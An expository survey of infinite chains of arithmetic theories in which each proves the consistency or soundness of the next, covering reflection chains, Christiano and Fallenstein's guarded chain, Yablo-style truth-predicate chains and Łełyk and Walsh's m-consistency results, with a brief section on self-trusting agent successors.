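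Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay answered him independently, and the answer appears in Smoryński's 1985 book. As Łełyk and Walsh state it, a program can list sound extensions T_0, T_1, T_2, ... of PA such that, for each n, T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). The other half of the theorem is that PA cannot prove the descent for all n at once, even if the theories are merely consistent. The argument by Löb's theorem that refuted the simplest chain proves this half too.

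Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, gave a different proof of the negative half, which applies Gödel's second theorem to a statement about all such sequences at once. They work over a theory much weaker than PA, but the idea is the same for PA. Let D be the sentence "some program lists theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... with the following three properties":

(a) T_0 is consistent.
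(b) Every T_n contains PA and proves Con(T_(n+1)).
(c) PA proves (b).

We now reason in PA + D and remove T_0 from the list. T_0 proves that the remaining list, T_1, T_2, T_3, ..., also has the three properties. It proves (b) because PA does, by (c). It proves (c) because (c) is a true Σ1 sentence. It proves (a) for the shorter list because (a) is then Con(T_1). So T_0 proves D. Since T_0 is consistent and contains PA, PA + D is consistent.

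PA + D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and D is false. If a sequence of the forbidden kind existed, D would be true, so no such sequence exists. Removing the first theory resembles raising every index by one, which did not work as an operation on proofs. It works here because D does not mention any particular list.

In both proofs, the theories in the sequence contain the theory that proves the descent. A stronger theory may still prove it. For example, PA + Con(ZF) proves the descent of the chain below, but no theory in the chain does.

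### One guarded axiom

Christiano and Fallenstein found their chain at the MIRI workshop of December 2013, as a variation on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. Fallenstein's note describes it as a remedy for the unsoundness of the earlier one. Each theory adds a single axiom to PA:

T_n = PA + (if ψ(n), then Con(T_(n+1))).

The note's guard uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. ZF works equally well, so let ψ(n) again be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". If ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each n by calculation, and T_n has the same theorems as PA + Con(T_(n+1)).

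The consistency proof for Visser's chain needs only a smaller tower. Let P_0 be PA, and let P_(k+1) be P_k + Con(P_k). Suppose, for example, 3 is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF. The axiom of T_3 is then trivially true, so T_3 is PA, which is P_0. T_2 is PA + Con(PA), which is P_1. T_1 is PA + Con(P_1), which is P_2, because P_1 adds only the axiom Con(PA) to PA, and Con(P_1) implies Con(PA). Similarly, T_0 is P_3.

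In general, if n is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, then T_0 has the same theorems as P_n. ZF proves that every P_k is consistent, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers. So ZF proves "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent", and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Hence if ZF is consistent, so are T_0 and the later theories.

Each T_n is also sound. Its only axiom not already in PA is "if ψ(n), then Con(T_(n+1))", which is true because, as we have just seen, T_(n+1) is consistent. This argument fails for the reflection chains, where the consistency of T_(n+1) guarantees the truth of only those axioms of T_n that concern Π1 formulas. One of the others, the reflection axiom for the sentence not-Con(ZF), is false.

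The proof of not-Con(ZF) also relied on that axiom. Consistency does not supply such an axiom, because not-Con(ZF) is a Σ1 sentence. The proof therefore does not carry over to the new chain.

In Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, T_0 neither proves nor refutes Con(ZF). It does not prove not-Con(ZF) because it is sound, and it does not prove Con(ZF) because ZF proves every theorem of T_0 and would then prove its own consistency. T_0 also does not settle whether the chain descends for ever. If some n coded a contradiction in ZF, T_n would be PA, which does not prove Con(T_(n+1)) unless PA is inconsistent. Since T_0 proves Con(PA), it proves that the chain descends for ever if and only if ZF is consistent. The theories in the reflection chains, by contrast, prove that their chain ends.

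### Soundness for Π1 sentences

T_n also proves that T_(n+1) is sound for Π1 sentences, since a theory's consistency implies the Π1 instances of its reflection schema. This implication holds because PA can check any counterexample to a Π1 sentence.

Suppose, for instance, that T_1 proved that a certain program never halts, but the program halts after 500 steps. Writing out the 500 steps would give a proof in PA that it halts. T_1 would therefore be inconsistent, but T_0 proves that T_1 is consistent.

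One consequence is that T_n contains T_(n+1). The extra axiom of T_(n+1) is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and T_(n+1) proves it, so T_n proves it too. If ZF is consistent, T_n is therefore the theory T_(n+1) + Con(T_(n+1)). As in the tower P_0, P_1, P_2, ..., each theory adds one consistency statement to the one below it, but here there is no lowest theory. In the reflection chains, by contrast, adding finitely many axioms to T_(n+1) never gives T_n.

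This does not extend beyond Π1 formulas, since T_0 does not prove reflection for Σ1 sentences, even for PA. Let π be the sentence Con(T_1), so that T_0 is PA + π, and suppose that T_0 proved that every Σ1 theorem of PA is true. We could then reason in T_0 as follows. If PA + π were inconsistent, PA would prove not-π, which is Σ1, so not-π would be true, contradicting the axiom π. Hence PA + π is consistent. T_0 would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

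The argument uses only the fact that π is a true Π1 sentence, so no chain whose theories add only true Π1 axioms to PA can do better.

The same limit affects ordinary mathematics. Suppose that PA + π proves that some program halts on every input, where π is a true Π1 sentence "every number has P". Then PA proves that, on each input, either the program halts or some number lacks P. If we modify the program so that it also searches for a number without P and stops if it finds one, PA proves that the modified program halts on every input. Since no number lacks P, the modified program does just what the original did. Adding true Π1 axioms to PA therefore never lets us prove that a program halts on every input if it runs longer than every program PA proves to halt. The number of steps in a Goodstein sequence, as a function of the starting number, grows faster than the running time of any program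 PA proves to halt on every input. So none of Christiano and Fallenstein's theories proves Goodstein's theorem, whereas every theory in the reflection chains does.

### "Never" and "eventually" as goals

In the agent setting, a parent that reasons in T_n can approve a successor that reasons in T_(n+1) if it has the reflection axiom for "if the agent takes the action b, then G", where G is the goal:

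for all b, if T_(n+1) proves "b → G", then b → G.

T_n proves this if "b → G" is Π1. It is Π1 when G is Π1 and a program can check whether the agent takes b, because "b → G" then has the form "for every time t, either the agent does not take b, or nothing has gone wrong before t". Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. This goal is Π1 only if a program can check whether the world still exists at time t. The note assumes that the world is computable and that only a bounded amount of computation can happen before t.

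The chain suits goals of the form "never do X", provided that one can check at each moment whether X is being done. An agent that reasons in T_0 can build one that reasons in T_1, and so on without end, and all of these agents rely on true axioms.

The chain fails for goals of the form "eventually do X", which are Σ1. Suppose the goal is for a lamp to be lit at some time, with no deadline. If the successor proves in T_1 that an action will lead to this, the lamp will be lit, since T_1 is sound. But T_0 does not prove Σ1 reflection for T_1, so in general the parent cannot conclude from the existence of the proof that the lamp will be lit. The parent therefore cannot show that the successor is safe to build, even though it is.

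A deadline removes the difficulty. Checking "the lamp is lit before noon" takes only a search of known length. For "whenever the lamp goes out, it is lit again within an hour", each time the lamp goes out can be checked with such a search, so the whole goal is Π1. Without the one-hour limit, it would be Π2, and the parent could not approve the successor in this way.

The reflection chains would let a parent approve successors with any goal expressible in the language of arithmetic, but they cause a problem exactly when the goal is that something eventually happens. If the goal is that a search for a contradiction in ZF eventually succeeds, the theories in these chains prove that it will be achieved whatever the agent does, so the agent would accept every action. No chain of sound theories can have the full reflection schema, so the goals must be restricted in some way if the theories are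 to be true.

### A guard that mentions T_0

Christiano and Fallenstein's chain does not have to involve set theory. Fallenstein remarks that the guard can refer to the chain's own first theory instead. Let ψ(n) now be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T_0", with the rest of the definition as before. The axiom of T_0 then refers to proofs in T_0, which the diagonal lemma allows.

The consistency proof becomes shorter. Suppose that T_0 is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. Then the guard of T_n fails, so T_n is PA, T_(n-1) is P_1, and so on, until T_0 is P_n. But P_n is sound and therefore consistent, which contradicts the assumption. The proof no longer needs Gödel's second theorem, because the supposed contradiction in T_0 makes the chain end.

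Let B be the sentence "for every k, P_k is consistent". All the reasoning up to "T_0 is P_n" takes place in PA, so PA proves that if B holds, T_0 is consistent. PA also proves the converse. If T_0 is consistent, every guard holds, and T_0 contains every P_k, by the same argument up the chain as for the levels RFN^k(PA). Hence every P_k is consistent. With this guard, PA therefore proves that Con(T_0) is equivalent to B.

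B is a modest assumption, because PA + RFN(PA), the first level of the reflection tower, proves it by induction on k. PA is consistent by reflection. If P_k is consistent but P_(k+1) is not, then PA refutes Con(P_k), so by reflection Con(P_k) is false, a contradiction. For the same reason, PA + RFN(PA) can replace ZF in the original guard. No level of the tower could replace ZF in the reflection chains.

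We could also put the new guard into a reflection chain, with RFN(T_(n+1)) in place of Con(T_(n+1)). The proof just given, with the levels RFN^k(PA) instead of P_k, would show that T_0 is consistent. But the argument that every theory in the reflection chains proves not-Con(ZF) applies to any theory the guard mentions, so T_0 would prove its own inconsistency. This cannot happen in the consistency chain, because T_0 is sound there.

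### The ordinal ε_0

Fallenstein correctly conjectured that all the theories in this chain have PA's ordinal, ε_0, because each adds only a true sentence of arithmetic to PA. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) state in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* that the ordinal stays the same even if one adds true axioms of the form "there is a set of numbers such that ...", where the part after "such that" is arithmetical.

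This is because logicians find these ordinals by translating proofs in PA into a system without induction axioms, in which one may infer "for all x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... Derivations in this system are infinite trees, whose heights are ordinals. Proofs in PA yield trees of height less than ε_0, even after one removes their detours, and a detour-free derivation that an ordering is well-founded must be roughly as high as the ordering is long. A true sentence of arithmetic has a tree of finite height, because one can build the sentence up from true equations and inequalities with the infinite rule. Using it as an axiom therefore reduces the height of a derivation by almost nothing.

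This also shows how little we learn about the chain from the result. Beklemishev and Pakhomov point out that PA + Con(ZF) also has the ordinal ε_0, although it proves the consistency of a theory far stronger than any in the chain. Jeon makes the same point with PA and PA + Con(PA) in *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024).

The two measures that gave ε_ω for the reflection chains both give ε_0 here. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε_0. It does not prove induction up to ε_0 itself, since that would give it reflection for PA, including the Σ1 instances. Induction up to ε_0 is also the least that must be added to PA to prove Con(T_n). It is enough because it yields RFN(PA), hence B, and hence Con(T_n). Induction up to a smaller ordinal is not enough, because T_n already proves it and does not prove its own consistency.

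Alan Turing provided a finer scale in the 1930s by studying what happens when one keeps adding consistency statements past the finite stages. Stage k of his progression over PA is P_k, stage ω is the union of all the P_k, and stage ω+1 adds the consistency of that union. The consistency of the union is equivalent to B, just as the consistency of the reflection tower's union is equivalent to A, so stage ω+1 is PA + B.

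All the theories in the chain lie strictly between these two stages, so the whole infinite chain fits within a single step of Turing's progression. Every T_n contains each P_k, which follows by working up the chain from T_(n+k). The inclusion is strict because T_n is stronger than T_(n+1), which also contains every P_k. PA + B proves Con(T_0) by cases, according to whether ZF is consistent, and so it proves all the axioms of the theories in the chain. No T_n proves B, because it would then prove its own consistency.

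This position depends on describing stage ω in the ordinary way. Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a way to describe the stages that makes the sentence provable at stage ω+1. As Beklemishev and Pakhomov explain, the description can have the truth of the sentence built into it. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", and suggested keeping to a few specific descriptions.

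## Chains of truth predicates

The chains so far are all built from provability. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries to build one from truth instead, by inverting Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates.

### Tarski's hierarchy and its reversal

By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory of arithmetic has a truth predicate for its whole language. The usual remedy is to limit the sentences φ to which the schema "Tr(φ) if and only if φ" applies. Bolander's *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic* studies which sets of sentences the schema can cover without contradiction. Tarski used a hierarchy in which Tr_0 applies to sentences of arithmetic, Tr_1 to sentences that may also contain Tr_0, Tr_2 to sentences that may contain Tr_0 and Tr_1, and so on. *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) continues the hierarchy past the finite levels and adds axioms so that any two predicates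 agree on the sentences that both cover.

Like the tower RFN^k(PA), this hierarchy can be as high as we like, but going down from any finite level we soon reach Tr_0. In the reversed hierarchy, Tr_n applies instead to formulas that contain only predicates with an index above n. For each such formula φ there is the axiom

for all x, Tr_n(φ(x)) if and only if φ(x).

Tr_0 now covers formulas that contain Tr_1, Tr_2, Tr_3, ..., and there is no lowest predicate. We treat the index as an ordinary variable, so a formula can begin with "for every m, Tr_m(...)".

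### One axiom for each index, or one for all

These axioms are consistent if we state them separately for n = 0, n = 1, n = 2 and so on, but inconsistent if we state them as a single axiom that begins "for every n".

Any proof from the separate axioms uses only finitely many of them, so there is a largest index N among the predicates that they define. Let Tr_m be true of nothing for every m above N. Formulas that contain only those predicates now have definite truth values, so we can let Tr_N be true of exactly the true ones. We then do the same for Tr_(N-1), and so on down to Tr_0. Every axiom in the proof holds under this interpretation, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. The interpretation doesn't change the natural numbers, so every arithmetical theorem of the theory is true.

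In the simplest chain, T_n is PA with the axioms for Tr_n, Tr_(n+1), Tr_(n+2) and so on. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* suggests, without a detailed check, that T_n can use Tr_n to prove that T_(n+1) is sound. The biconditionals alone do not seem to be enough, because they treat each formula separately. But the argument works if we give every predicate the compositional axioms, allow induction for all formulas of the language, and add the axiom that, for m > n, Tr_n(Tr_m(y)) holds if and only if Tr_m(y) does.

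We then reason in T_n about the first false line of a proof in T_(n+1), as in the consistency proof in T+. The only new case is an axiom about Tr_(n+1) or a later predicate. T_n has those axioms too, so it can prove that they are true. So T_n proves that every theorem of T_(n+1) is true, and RFN(T_(n+1)) follows. PA can verify this for all n at once, so by the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay the theories are inconsistent.

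With the separate axioms, the argument fails at the axioms about later predicates. T_n would have to prove in a single statement that the axioms for Tr_m are true for every m above n, but it has those axioms only separately for each m.

### Yablo's sequence

A more direct contradiction needs only the biconditionals. In 1985 Stephen Yablo described an infinite sequence of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them is true, then the next one is untrue, and so are all the sentences after that. But the next one states that all the sentences after it are untrue, so it is both true and untrue. Hence none of the sentences is true. But then, as *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points* (2013) sets out, all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true.

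In the reversed hierarchy, the diagonal lemma gives sentences Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, ... such that Y_n is

for every m above n, not Tr_m(Y_m).

Every truth predicate in Y_n has an index above n, so the axiom for Tr_n applies to Y_n. We first refute Y_n for a given n.

1. Suppose Y_n. Then Tr_(n+1)(Y_(n+1)) fails.
2. Y_n also implies that Tr_m(Y_m) fails for every m above n+1, which is what Y_(n+1) states. So Y_(n+1) holds.
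3. By the axiom for Tr_(n+1), Tr_(n+1)(Y_(n+1)) holds, contradicting 1.

So Y_n is false. If the axiom covers all indices at once, this argument does too, and we can go on.

4. For every n, Y_n is false, so Tr_n(Y_n) fails by the axiom for Tr_n.
5. Tr_m(Y_m) therefore fails for every m above 0, which means that Y_0 holds. This contradicts the refutation of Y_0.

With separate axioms, the theory refutes each Y_n, but it cannot carry out line 4, which is about all of them together. We can do so from outside the theory. If all these refutations were correct, no Y_m would be true, and so every Y_n would be true, a contradiction. Hence no interpretation of the truth predicates over the ordinary natural numbers makes all the theorems of this theory true. The theory is consistent, and its arithmetical theorems are true, but it has only nonstandard models.

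Jeffrey Ketland found the same pattern in 2005 for a single predicate that applies to all of Yablo's sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one formula generates the sentences, and adding the biconditional for each of them separately gives a consistent theory with no standard model. Adding one general biconditional for all of them gives a contradiction. Ketland also showed that the theory stays consistent if we keep the general biconditional but define the sentences one by one.

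Philosophers disagree about whether Yablo's paradox involves self-reference. Each sentence refers only to later ones, but Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the formula generating the sequence refers to itself, as the liar sentence does. The formula Ax for the simplest chain is similar, since each theory refers only to the next, but the description of all of them refers to itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo later concluded that Tarski's separation of languages into levels avoids paradox only if the levels also reach a bottom.

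### The guard

The remedy in *Waterfall Truth Predicates* is to put the guard ψ(n) in front of the axiom for Tr_n:

if ψ(n), then for all x, Tr_n(φ(x)) if and only if φ(x).

PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so the theory still proves every particular biconditional and refutes each Y_n. The author concluded that the theory is unsound and unlikely to be very useful, and added that it would be inconsistent if it could carry out the outside reasoning about the whole sequence.

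If we state the guarded axioms separately for each n, the guard makes no difference, because PA proves each ψ(n) and so the guarded axioms are equivalent to the unguarded ones. The theory is consistent, as we have seen, but not because of the guard.

If we state the guarded axiom for all n at once, the theory is inconsistent, despite the guard. To show this, we change Yablo's sentences so that they skip the indices at which the guard fails. Let Z_n be

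for every m above n, if ψ(m), then not Tr_m(Z_m).

PA proves that infinitely many numbers do not code a contradiction in ZF, since, for example, infinitely many numbers code proofs of 0 = 0. So for every n there is a least m > n such that ψ(m) holds. The argument for Y_n now works for Z_n, with m in place of n+1. If Z_n holds, then Tr_m(Z_m) fails but Z_m holds, contradicting the axiom for Tr_m. So every Z_n is false, and it follows as before that Z_0 is true.

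A reply to the post proposes the stricter guard G(n), the one in Visser's chain. The theories are then

T_n = PA + (for every m from n on, if G(m), then for all x, Tr_m(φ(x)) if and only if φ(x)),

with one such axiom for each suitable formula φ. For the reflection chains, it made no difference to the theorems which of the two guards we used if ZF is consistent. Here only the stricter guard avoids a contradiction. If G fails at some index, it fails at every later one, so there need not be a next index at which the guard holds.

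Within T_n, the assumption that ZF is consistent implies G(m) for every m. The axiom then holds unguarded for all indices from n on, and Yablo's sequence gives a contradiction. Hence every T_n still proves not-Con(ZF), the same false theorem as in the reflection chains. This proof uses only the diagonal lemma that produces Yablo's sentences, whereas the proof for reflection chains needed Löb's theorem.

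### Hilton's model

The reply proves these theories consistent by a method it credits to Jacob Hilton. As with Visser's chain, we work in ZF, suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. We then construct a model of T_0.

The numbers of the model are the ordinary natural numbers. For m ≥ n, Tr_m is true of nothing. For m < n, Tr_m is true of exactly the formulas that are true in the model and whose truth predicates all have an index above m. We interpret these predicates in order from Tr_(n-1) down to Tr_0, so the truth of each such formula depends only on predicates that we have already interpreted.

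All the axioms of T_0 hold in this model. For m < n, the biconditionals for Tr_m hold by construction. For m ≥ n, the guard G(m) fails, so the axioms for Tr_m hold vacuously. T_0 contains all the later theories, so they hold in the model too.

If 3 is the smallest code of a contradiction, Tr_3 and all later predicates are true of nothing. Y_2 states that Tr_m(Y_m) fails for every m above 2, so it is true, as are Y_3, Y_4 and the rest. Tr_2 works properly because 2 is below 3, so Tr_2(Y_2) holds, which makes Y_1 and Y_0 false. In general, if n is the smallest code of a contradiction, Yablo's sentences are false up to Y_(n-2) and true from Y_(n-1) on, so the paradox does not arise.

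ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent. If ZF is consistent, then so is T_0, by the argument already given for Visser's chain.

We can also carry out Hilton's construction inside a model of ZF + not-Con(ZF), where the smallest code of a contradiction is a nonstandard number e. Every standard number is below e-1, so every Y_n with a standard index is false. The first true one is Y_(e-1), which has infinitely many false sentences before it. This is how T_0 can refute each Y_n and still prove that a later one is true.

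Hilton's model also satisfies the compositional axioms and induction for formulas that contain the truth predicates, because below n each predicate expresses actual truth in the model. We can therefore add both to the theories, making the axioms for Tr_m conditional on G(m). T_n can prove G(n) by calculation, and then prove the soundness of T_(n+1) by the first-false-line argument. The result is a consistent chain in which each theory proves the full reflection schema for the next, as hoped for in the post.

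### Formulas that quantify over the index

The reply leaves one difficulty open. The axiom for Tr_m applies only to formulas that contain no predicates except those with an index above m. If every index is a written numeral, a program can check this by reading the formula. But the guarded axiom and Yablo's sentences both quantify over the index, and then the form of a formula may not show which predicates it uses. Consider the formula

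Tr_k(y), where k is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, or 0 if there is none.

To tell whether this formula uses only predicates above Tr_5, we would have to know whether ZF is consistent. The person who replied was confident that "something can be worked out" but did not pursue it.

One solution is to build the restriction into the formulas. For any formula φ and any m, we replace each part of the form Tr_k(y) with "k is above m, and Tr_k(y)". A program can make this replacement without knowing the value of k, and the truth of the new formula depends only on predicates above Tr_m. If we allow only such formulas in the axiom for Tr_m, a program can recognise the axioms of T_0, and Hilton's construction works unchanged. Yablo's sentences are still covered, since Y_n uses Tr_m only for m above n.

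Even if formulas could not quantify over the index, the theories would not be true. In any interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers that satisfies the biconditionals, Tr_(n+1) is true of the sentence Tr_m(Y_m), for m above n+1, exactly when Tr_m(Y_m) holds. We can therefore express Y_n with the single predicate Tr_(n+1), applied to the sentences Tr_m(Y_m) for all these m. The variable m then occurs only in the codes of sentences, which the restriction allows, so Yablo's argument again rules out the interpretation.

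*Waterfall Truth Predicates* suggests that Christiano and Fallenstein's chain of sound theories has no counterpart with truth predicates, and Yablo's sequence supports this. Christiano and Fallenstein's chain is sound because it requires trust only in Π1 sentences. Limiting the biconditionals to formulas of the same form would not help, because Y_n has only one unbounded quantifier, "for every m above n", followed by a single use of a truth predicate.

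## Chains of partly sound theories that no program can list

The theories in the reflection chains are unsound, and Christiano and Fallenstein's sound theories prove only that the next one is consistent. In an intermediate kind of chain, each theory proves, correctly, that the next is sound for sentences up to some fixed complexity. Łełyk and Walsh built such chains for every level of complexity, but from the second level on, no program can generate them in a form the theories can use.

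### m-consistency

A Π_m sentence starts with m alternating quantifiers, beginning with "for every", followed by a checkable condition. A Σ_m sentence begins with "for some" instead, and the negation of a Π_m sentence is Σ_m. For example, "there are only finitely many twin primes" is Σ_2, because it means that for some number x and every y above x, y and y+2 are not both prime.

A theory T is *m-consistent* if T + π is consistent for every true Π_m sentence π. With m = 0 this is ordinary consistency, because PA proves every true checkable statement. For larger m, m-consistency is a form of soundness. An extension T of PA is m-consistent if and only if all its Π_(m+1) theorems are true:

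- Suppose that T proves a false Π_(m+1) sentence "for every x, σ(x)", where σ is Σ_m. Then σ(n) is false for some number n, although T proves it. So not-σ(n) is a true Π_m sentence that is inconsistent with T.
- Suppose that T is inconsistent with a true Π_m sentence π. Then T proves not-π, which is a false Σ_m sentence. A Σ_m sentence becomes Π_(m+1) if we put an idle "for every" in front of it, so T has a false Π_(m+1) theorem.

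The second half also shows that checking the Σ_m theorems is enough. When m = 0, this is the fact that all Π1 theorems of a consistent extension of PA are true.

Like the other limited grades of reflection, m-consistency can be expressed by a single sentence, written mCon(T). If a program can list T's axioms, this sentence is Π_(m+1). The reflection schema RFN(T) is equivalent to all the sentences 0Con(T), 1Con(T), 2Con(T), ... together. So in the reflection chains, each theory proves mCon of the next for every m, but none of them is even 1-consistent.

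### How much a chain can prove

All theories in a chain with full reflection have only nonstandard models, so no such chain avoids this failure. Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem and credits it to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If T_0 were sound, it would be consistent with the true sentence that the rest of the sequence descends, and the hypothesis that such a chain exists would prove its own consistency.

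Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program lists theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... such that T_0 is 2-consistent and each T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 2-consistent. If such a list existed, "every T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 2-consistent" would be a true Π2 sentence, so T_0 would be consistent with it, and the argument about the rest of the sequence would work. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states the theorem for theories whose Σ2 theorems are true, which is an equivalent condition.

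A 1-consistent theory need only be consistent with true Π1 sentences, so the argument does not apply to it. Pakhomov and Walsh found a chain for this case. Their base theory is elementary arithmetic, or EA, which is much weaker than PA, and T_n is EA plus one sentence that makes two claims about some number p:

- p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ2, the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas.
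- If we start from EA and add 1-consistency statements p − n times, the result is still 1-consistent.

IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentence, so no such p exists and the added sentence is false. In a model of T_n, however, p is larger than every ordinary number, so subtracting 1 from it any ordinary number of times never reaches 0. Each subtraction uses up one of the 1-consistency statements, which is how T_n proves that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh chose the sentence so that, although false, it implies no false Π2 sentence.

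### A guard about truth

Łełyk and Walsh's construction is a version of Visser's chain with a different guard. Fix a number m, and let Q_0 be PA and Q_(k+1) be PA + mCon(Q_k). Every level of this tower is sound. Let S be PA together with the sentence "for every k, Q_k is m-consistent", which is therefore true. (Łełyk and Walsh let S have less induction and allow other base theories.) The guard is now

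G_m(n): for every k up to n, if k codes a proof in S of a Σ_m sentence, then that sentence is true.

The chain is

T_n = PA + mCon(T_(n+1)), if G_m(n) holds,
T_n = PA, if G_m(n) fails.

Truth for Σ_m sentences is definable in arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma again gives a formula τ(n, x) that means "x codes an axiom of T_n".

A program can evaluate Visser's guard by inspection, but whether the new guard holds depends on whether certain sentences are true. When m = 1, a program can still confirm the guard when it holds, because a search will confirm any true Σ1 sentence. The program can therefore list the axioms of T_n by starting with those of PA and adding the last axiom once its searches have succeeded.

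This no longer works when m = 2. Suppose that the number 500 coded a proof in S that there are only finitely many twin primes. To evaluate G_2(500), we would have to find out whether this is true, and we could never do that by searching for pairs of primes. No program can list all the true Σ2 sentences, so no program can evaluate the guard by following its definition.

Because S is sound, the guard holds for every n, so a program that skipped it and printed the axioms of PA and the sentence mCon(T_(n+1)) for each n would print the right axioms. Let U_n be the theory this program prints. T_n and U_n have the same theorems but different descriptions, and T_n proves the m-consistency of T_(n+1) only under the description with the guard. To get from this to the m-consistency of U_(n+1), T_n would have to prove G_m(n+1), and therefore every Σ_m sentence that has a proof in S with a code up to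 n+1. For m = 2, Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem implies that some T_n cannot do this, since otherwise the theories U_n would form a chain of the kind that the theorem excludes.

### The proof of m-consistency

The proof that T_0 is m-consistent follows the four steps used for Visser's chain, with S in place of ZF. At two points it uses true sentences that PA cannot prove, where the earlier proof used calculation.

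1. Reason in S, and suppose that S is not m-consistent. Then S proves a false Σ_m sentence. Let n be the smallest code of such a proof, and let A be the sentence it proves. The guard fails at n, so T_n is PA.

In Visser's chain, PA could verify that the guard failed. Here PA can verify that n codes a proof of A, but in general it can't verify that A is false. However, not-A is a true Π_m sentence, and PA + not-A proves that T_n is PA. So Q_1 + not-A proves mCon(T_n) and contains T_(n-1). Next, Q_2 proves that Q_1 is m-consistent. Adding a true Π_m sentence to an m-consistent theory leaves it m-consistent, so Q_2 + not-A proves mCon(T_(n-1)) and contains T_(n-2). The nth such step shows that Q_n + not-A contains T_0. By the extra axiom of S, Q_n is m-consistent, so Q_n + not-A is too, and therefore so is T_0.

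2. S thus proves "if S is not m-consistent, then T_0 is m-consistent", and therefore "if T_0 is not m-consistent, then S is m-consistent".

3. Suppose that T_0 is in fact not m-consistent. In Visser's case, ZF proved the corresponding fact because it was a Σ1 sentence. Now the fact is only Σ_(m+1), and S need not prove it. It has the form "some x has the Π_m property R", so we take a number a that has R and let π be the true Π_m sentence "a has R". S + π is consistent because S is sound.

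4. S + π proves that T_0 is not m-consistent, and so by step 2 that S is m-consistent. Since π is one of its axioms, it can conclude that S is consistent with π. So S + π proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

Hence T_0 is m-consistent. The later theories are then m-consistent by the same induction as for Visser's chain, since mCon(T_(n+1)) is a Π_(m+1) sentence.

Every theory in the chain is therefore sound, since its only axiom beyond PA is the true sentence mCon(T_(n+1)). Christiano and Fallenstein's chain is sound for the same reason, and the case m = 0 is a version of that chain. The case m = 1 gives sound theories that a program can list, and each proves that the next is 1-consistent. By contrast, Pakhomov and Walsh's theories for that case each contain a false axiom.

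Łełyk and Walsh's proof uses a second true sentence alongside not-A. This sentence lists witnesses for the Σ_m sentences with proofs below n, and so determines each earlier theory. For the argument above, it is enough that T_k never has more axioms than PA and mCon(T_(k+1)).

### Axioms or program numbers

These results depend on how a theory is described, so we have to be clear about what describing a whole sequence involves. Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, credits Feferman with discovering that a theory's consistency statement can have arbitrary strength, depending on the description. If we allow complex enough descriptions, the question about chains becomes trivial. Let T be the theory with the axiom 0 = 0 and, if PA is m-consistent, all the axioms of PA. Since PA is m-consistent, T is just PA. But PA proves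 that T is m-consistent, because either T has only the axiom 0 = 0, or T is PA and PA is m-consistent. Under this description, the sequence PA, PA, PA, ... is a chain.

In *A classification of incompleteness statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2025) use the same device in second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers. They consider eight possible generalizations of Gödel's second theorem to theories that no program can list. Two are true, and the other six have counterexamples that use contrived definitions.

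The definition in our example is Π_(m+1), so the interesting chains have simpler definitions. Łełyk and Walsh consider two ways a formula τ can define a sequence.

A formula τ(n, x) can define the chain by axioms, where τ(n, x) means that x codes an axiom of T_n. T_n then has to prove that the theory whose axioms are the x satisfying τ(n+1, x) is m-consistent. The formula for the chain above is of this kind.

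*By program numbers.* τ(n, e) means that the program with number e lists the axioms of T_n. The requirement on T_n then has two versions. In the uniform version, T_n proves "for every e, if τ(n+1, e), then program e lists an m-consistent theory". In the non-uniform version, if the program for T_(n+1) has number 735, for example, T_n proves "program 735 lists an m-consistent theory" and need not mention τ. The two versions coincide if a program can compute the sequence of numbers, because T_n can then verify that 735 is the right number.

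In the uniform version, T_n must also prove that some e satisfies τ(n+1, e), since otherwise its statement about every such e might be vacuous. For the non-uniform version, Łełyk and Walsh's negative result covers only sequences in which each T_n proves this.

The table gives their results for extensions of PA. They prove some of them over weaker theories.

| How τ defines the sequence | Definitions for which there is a chain | Definitions for which there is none |
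|---|---|---|
| By axioms | Σ_m, for every m; Π_(m−1), for m ≥ 1 | Σ_(m−1), for m ≥ 2 |
| By program numbers, uniform | Π_m, for every m | Σ_m, for m ≥ 2 |
| By program numbers, non-uniform, with a provably existing next number | checkable, for m = 0 and m = 1 | Σ_m, for m ≥ 2 |

Every entry in the last column comes from the argument Pakhomov and Walsh used. T_0 is m-consistent, so it is consistent with the sentence "the rest of the sequence descends" if that sentence is Π_m.

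If τ gives the axioms, the sentence has the form "for every n there is an x such that x is an axiom of T_n and ...", where x may be a conjunction of several axioms. The sentence is Π_m if τ is Σ_(m−1). If τ is Π_(m−1), the quantifier "there is an x" adds a level, so the sentence is Π_(m+1) and the argument fails.

If τ gives program numbers, we can write "for every n and e, if τ(n, e), then program e lists a theory that proves ...". Here τ comes after "if", which in effect negates it, so the sentence is Π_m when τ is Σ_m. The argument therefore excludes more definitions when τ gives program numbers than when it gives axioms.

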